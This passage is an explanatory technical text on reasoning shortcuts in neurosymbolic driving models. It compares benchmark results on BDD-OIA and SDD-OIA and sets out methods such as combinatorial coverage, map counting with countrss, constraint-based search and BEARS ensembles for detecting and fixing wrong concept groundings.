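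SDD-OIA meets the two main assumptions of the theory by construction, because its generator ensures that every concept is visible from the car and that the concepts determine the actions. BDD-OIA seems not to meet them. The overview by Marconato and colleagues treats it as if it did, but Bortolotti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their counting software requires these assumptions and therefore works for every task in their collection except BDD-OIA. The missing reasons for left turns support the view that BDD-OIA doesn't meet the assumptions, at least for the annotated concepts.

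The different conditions in the final test are the emergency rules for the autonomous ambulance. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Model | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts | F1 on labels, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
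| Network using CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The concept bottleneck model received labels for nine safety-relevant concepts in about 700 images, which is probably why it has the highest concept score. The last two models have no concept outputs, so Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the concepts from the networks' internal activity. They acknowledge that this method can underestimate what a network has learned.

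DeepProbLog's concept collapse was 0.86, meaning it used only about 14% of the concept combinations that occurred in the test data or in its own predictions. Merging is therefore common even when the images are clean and the annotations are correct.

The drop under the emergency rules is only an indirect sign of bad grounding. The concept bottleneck model has the best concept score but the lowest score in the last column. The highest score in that column belongs to the network using CLIP features, which has the lowest concept score and doesn't receive the new rules. Differences in the models' other parts clearly also affect this test, so it works best as a before-and-after comparison for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which do apply the new rules.

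### Several causes for the same low score

Missing combinations would lead to poor concepts in BDD-OIA, but so would several other problems. The stopping rule treats its six reasons alike, so the extractor can merge or swap them. That is enough to explain the collapsed confusion matrices, even with full coverage.

Annotation errors can't cause a shortcut when DeepProbLog trains on action labels alone, because it isn't given the concept annotations. They can lower the measured score of a model that identifies the concepts correctly, and Hosseini Azad and colleagues show examples in which their network's output is more accurate than the annotation. If the names of the concepts are wrong too, the measured score could be far too low. But annotation errors can't fully explain the low scores, since DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also scored below 0.5 on the synthetic scenes, where the generator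 supplies the annotations.

Some concepts are simply difficult or rare. Even with concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 0.605, so a lack of supervision can't explain the remaining shortfall of about 0.4. The 2026 network was trained on labels for the three rarest explanations, which occur in 150, 154 and 163 images, but its F1 on each was 0. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's score by about 0.21. This is the part of its original shortfall most plausibly due to shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from missing combinations, symmetric rules or the unrestricted extractor.

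None of these experiments isolates the effect of coverage. Researchers would have to train the same model on driving datasets of equal size that differ only in the concept combinations they contain. BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA differ in almost everything else too, from the realism of the images to the frequency of each action. The emergency test on SDD-OIA changes the rules after training but not the training images.

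Researchers could run the missing experiment with the SDD-OIA generator. They could render two training sets with the same number of images, pedestrians and red lights. In the first set, every pedestrian in the car's way would be at a red light. In the second, some would step out where there is no other reason to stop. SDD-OIA also records a bounding box for each object, so separate networks could process the pedestrians and the traffic lights. The equations predict that, with this separation, the pedestrian detector can stay permanently off only when trained on the first set. A network that processes the whole image could merge the two concepts when trained on either set.

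## How can gaps in coverage be found and filled?

Before training a network, engineers can check whether a dataset allows more than one grounding of the symbols. To do this, they need the rules and the true concepts for at least a sample of images. Some problems show up only after training, when several models fit the same labels with different concepts.

### Counting pairs of values

Software testers also face more combinations of settings than they can try. They usually choose tests that together include every combination of values for any two, three or four settings. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), studies of real software found that such tests can expose more than 90% of failures.

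The same idea gives a measure for datasets. The t-way coverage is the share of all possible value combinations of any t concepts that occur in the data:

t-way coverage = (t-way value combinations in the data) / (possible t-way value combinations)

With t = 2, it counts pairs of values. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply this measure to driving data. Twenty driving conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion complete combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values, and a single image covers 190 of these pairs. There are 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260, apparently because it multiplies by 9 instead of 27.)

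Impossible combinations, such as a traffic light that is both red and green, should not count as gaps. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes how to search a table of data for combinations with too few examples, and makes a similar point about teenagers with graduate degrees.

*Measuring Test Quality with Combinatorial Coverage*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, also defines a stricter measure called "simple" coverage, which counts two variables as covered only if every possible pair of their values occurs in the tests. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* gives an example with four yes-or-no variables and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. These tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%, but only two of the six pairs of variables have all four of their value pairs, so the simple coverage is 33%.

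Several groups have applied such counts to machine-learning data. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) counts class-concept pairs and finds that 53.9% never occur in the training data of CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Many of these gaps are probably harmless, because the missing pairs combine a species with a feature it doesn't have.

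Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four properties: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where a second network places the image in its internal space. For digits rotated by 30 degrees, accuracy was 76% on images whose pairs of property values had all occurred in training and 51% on the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. But coverage and error were unrelated when the researchers left out the fourth property, so an audit can miss an important gap if it omits the relevant property.

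### Full pairwise coverage with the wrong concepts

Suppose the driving task has a third reason to stop, a stationary car ahead. Each scene is written in the order pedestrian, red light, car. The three concepts have 12 pairs of values, and a factorised extractor has 4³ = 64 possible maps. The table compares four small datasets.

| Scenes in the data | Pairwise coverage | Maps that fit (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
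| 000, 111 | 50% | 7 |
| 000, 100, 010, 001 | 75% | 1 |
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 100% | 4 |
| 100, 010, 001, 111 | 100% | 41 |

The second dataset has no pair in which two objects are present, yet it determines the grounding, just as 00, 01 and 10 did with two concepts. Its coverage is 0% by the stricter measure of Kuhn and colleagues.

The third dataset contains every pair of values, but each "stop" scene has two reasons to stop. Any two working detectors are enough to label every scene correctly, so the pedestrian detector can be permanently off. In the last dataset, every label is "stop", so any map in which at least one detector is always on fits the labels.

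Pairwise coverage is useful in software testing because a fault often appears as soon as two particular settings occur together. But a wrong grounding can go unnoticed in a scene that contains both concepts of a pair if another concept already determines the label. Pairwise coverage depends only on the concepts in the data, so an audit of grounding must also use the rules that determine labels from concepts.

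### Counting the maps that survive

The countrss tool of Bortolotti and colleagues counts the surviving maps, which are those that give the right label for every combination in the data. It writes this condition as one large logical formula, so that each solution is a surviving map. A standard program then counts the solutions, exactly for small tasks and approximately for larger ones.

In its usual setting, countrss assumes a factorised extractor but allows the concepts to be swapped. For the two-concept driving task with full support, it would therefore count two maps, the intended one and the swap. Users can add constraints, for example to fix which output responds to which object or to include concept labels.

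Bortolotti and colleagues ran countrss on a rule that gives the label 1 only if three bits are all 1. With all eight combinations in the data, it found six maps, one for each order of the bits. With a single example labelled 1, it found 48 maps, and with a single example labelled 0, 336. Dividing these counts by the six orders gives 1, 8 and 56 maps out of 64.

The three-object stopping rule gives the same numbers, with the empty street corresponding to the example labelled 1. An empty street alone excludes 56 of the 64 maps, while any single "stop" scene excludes only eight.

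### Searching for one wrong map

To establish that the grounding is unique, it is enough to show that no wrong map survives, without counting them all. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* does this with answer-set programming, in which the user describes what a solution looks like and a solver searches for one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe all possible mappings from the network's outputs to concept values.
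2. Add the rules and training examples as constraints.
3. Check that the intended mapping satisfies them.
4. Exclude the intended mapping and search for another.

If the search finds no wrong mapping, the intended mapping is the only one that fits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the procedure found 35 wrong mappings, but only one when every digit had to have a different value. Both figures match the counts made by hand.

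For BDD-OIA, it reached its limit of 10,000 mappings in about half a second. But the researchers used eight hand-made scenes instead of the real dataset, so this result doesn't measure BDD-OIA's coverage.

Xu disputed part of this framework in August 2026. To explain how the surviving mappings are related, the framework uses relabellings that turn one solution into another. Its definition applies the same relabelling to every concept, so all concepts must share one list of values. In CLE4EVR, a benchmark with images of two objects, the default settings have two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. The definition doesn't specify how to translate these into a common list.

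Xu tried the most direct translation, which numbers the values and pads every list to the same length. The rule in CLE4EVR requires the two objects to match in colour, shape and material, and 12 combinations of these concepts satisfy it. Allowed relabellings connect only 6 of the 66 pairs of these combinations in the padded version, but all 66 if each concept keeps its own list. Reordering the shapes also changed which of them the padded version treated as interchangeable.

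This is a strong objection to using that definition on concepts of different types. It doesn't show that the procedure misses wrong mappings, and Xu doesn't claim that the published counts are incorrect. The search for a second mapping doesn't need relabellings, and a shared list of values is natural for digits.

The published results for the driving benchmarks are still hard to interpret. One version of the check requires every output to have a different value, which is impossible for 21 yes-or-no detectors because each can only take one of the same two values. Xu notes that the paper doesn't give the encoding behind its benchmark results.

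Its repair results raise a similar doubt. When the procedure finds a wrong mapping, it can fix the meaning of one output on which that mapping is wrong, then search again. No output needs fixing twice, so 21 rounds should be enough for 21 outputs. Yet the paper reports that SDD-OIA still had wrong mappings after 100 rounds. The encoding may be the reason. It is safer to give each concept its own values and publish the encoding with the result.

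### What the auditor has to know

All these checks need the support as input, so someone must know the true concepts. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), which proposes pairwise coverage for driving data, explicitly assumes that the dataset already has labels for every condition in the audit.

Annotating a random sample takes less work than annotating every image, but a sample is better at showing that a combination occurs than that it is missing. A single image of a lone pedestrian proves that this combination is in the support. If 500 annotated images contain none, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 0.6%, so there could still be about 96 such images among the 16,082 training images of BDD-OIA. The labels can reduce the number of images to check. In the simplified driving task, for example, "go" implies an empty street, so only the "stop" images need annotation.

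The trained extractor can't replace the annotators, because if it has learned the merging map, an audit based on its output would find no pedestrians. A separately trained pedestrian detector could select images for people to check.

### Models that agree on labels and disagree on concepts

Disagreement between trained models can reveal an ambiguous concept without any concept labels. If two extractors fit the task labels equally well but one predicts a red light where the other predicts a pedestrian, the task labels don't determine which is right.

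Training the same network several times may not reveal this, because every run can learn the same shortcut. The method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* therefore trains the extractors one after another and rewards each new one for predicting the labels, giving concepts that differ from the ensemble's average, and being uncertain about its concepts. The final prediction averages the members' outputs, and five to ten members were enough in the experiments.

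The table shows DeepProbLog's calibration error on the BDD-OIA concepts, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | All concepts | Forward and stop | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| BEARS | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The members of the ordinary ensemble are also trained to differ, but without regard to the rules. BEARS's lower errors mean that its confidence is more realistic, not that it recognises pedestrians better. The researchers measured accuracy against the BDD-OIA annotations, so the problems with those annotations affect these figures too.

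Disagreement between extractors can come from a missing scene, a symmetric rule or an image that is hard to read, and disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. Agreement doesn't prove that the grounding is correct, because a small set of extractors can't represent every surviving map. On MNIST-Half, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. With a shared reader, the equations also determine 1, so the uncertainty about that digit was unnecessary in that case.

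A single ordinary extractor has difficulty representing this kind of uncertainty because it predicts each concept independently. *Constraint-Based Analysis* cites a later result by van Krieken and colleagues, from 2025, showing that independent predictions prevent a model from correctly representing uncertainty about combinations, as was the case with pairs of digits. An ensemble avoids this problem by averaging its members' complete answers, and a diffusion model avoids it with a single extractor.

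### Choosing the next scene

When missing scenes are the problem, the list of surviving maps can show which scene to look for first.

Suppose all the driving data come from one busy crossing, where people cross whenever the cars have a red light and at no other time. The data contain three scenes: an empty street (000), pedestrians at a red light (110), and the same with a stationary car ahead (111). The empty street leaves each detector either correct or permanently off. The other two scenes require the pedestrian detector or the red-light detector to work, but not both. Six maps fit, five of them wrong. The working detectors in the wrong maps are:

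- only the pedestrian detector
- only the red-light detector
- the pedestrian and red-light detectors
- the pedestrian and car detectors
- the red-light and car detectors

A new scene removes a map if none of the map's working detectors responds to anything in the scene.

| Extra scene | Wrong maps removed | Maps left | New pairwise coverage (now 8 of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone (001) | 3 | 3 | 10 of 12 |
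| Pedestrian alone (100) | 2 | 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Red light alone (010) | 2 | 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Pedestrian and car (101) | 1 | 5 | 10 of 12 |
| Red light and car (011) | 1 | 5 | 10 of 12 |

The lone car is the most useful single addition because it removes three of the five wrong maps. Pairwise coverage would rank it equal to the last two scenes, which remove only one each.

Counting the maps treats all errors as equally serious. An engineer who can add only one scene might reasonably choose one with just a pedestrian, since it removes both maps in which the pedestrian detector is off. The grounding is unique only if the data include a scene of each of the three objects alone.

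### Real scenes, simulated scenes and new rules

The most direct way to fill a gap is to add real photographs of the missing combination. They need only their usual labels, but they are hard to find. If a lone pedestrian appears in one image out of 10,000, collecting 100 examples means searching about a million independent images.

It usually makes sense to add new combinations before collecting more images of familiar ones. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on combinations missing from their training data. The generators drew the right number of objects in 38.2% of cases when the training data contained 25% of the combinations of colour and number, and in 97.4% when it contained 75%. More images of the same combinations brought no consistent improvement.

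Collecting every combination is not always the best approach. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), when demonstrations were limited, robots learned more from a small, carefully chosen set of tasks than from demonstrations spread over all tasks. The difference shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. Both papers are about applying known concepts in new combinations, so they are only indirect evidence about grounding.

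Simulation makes rare scenes easy to produce. SDD-OIA's generator, for example, can render them on request. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that proposes scenes to increase coverage and produces them with a traffic simulator and image synthesis. A learned image generator is riskier than a renderer here, because it may draw the missing combination badly if its own training data also lacked it. Even good simulated images may not be enough, because an unrestricted extractor could learn to recognise simulated pedestrians and still report real ones as red lights.

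No new scene can remove the swap, so engineers need to change the rules or the task, or annotate concepts. Adding a second task can work without new images, as joint training on sums and products did for digits. A new rule may require new scenes, as the rule about red and green lights did.

### Annotating the right combinations

Concept annotations can exclude both kinds of wrong map, and a few can be enough if the surviving maps are known. *Constraint-Based Analysis* recommends asking about the output on which these maps disagree most. In its example with the digits 0 to 3, learning which output stands for 0 reduces the eight readings with four different values to two, and then learning which stands for 1 leaves only the intended reading. The paper's repair procedure needed two such answers on MNIST-EvenOdd, one for each chain of digits, and 21 on the paper's version of BDD-OIA, one for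 every concept.

For larger tasks, an ensemble can help choose what to annotate. One BEARS experiment, on a task with coloured shapes, started with DeepProbLog and ten annotated red squares, then requested labels for the objects with the most uncertain concepts. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests. It levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by the uncertainty of a single DeepProbLog model, which was too confident to guide the choice well.

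Choosing examples to annotate at random also favours common combinations. This is a serious problem for an unrestricted extractor, because its answer for one combination doesn't constrain its answer for another. In the two-concept driving task with full support, 27 maps fit the labels. Annotating empty streets and lone red lights reduces the number to 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, because a lone pedestrian and a pedestrian at a red light still have three possible readings each.

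Suppose only 1% of images show a pedestrian. The two annotated combinations then make up 99% of the data, and an extractor can read all of them correctly while reporting every pedestrian as a red light. If the engineers also annotate pedestrians at red lights, they may have covered 99.99% of the images, but a pedestrian without a red light still has three possible readings.

In BDD-OIA, 280 concept combinations lead to "stop". Even if annotators labelled every image of the 100 most common ones, an unrestricted extractor could map each of the other 180 to any of the 280 and still predict "stop" correctly. That allows 280¹⁸⁰ mappings, or about 10⁴⁴⁰. If the model used a separate detector for each object, correctly labelled pedestrians at red lights would also determine how it classifies a pedestrian alone.
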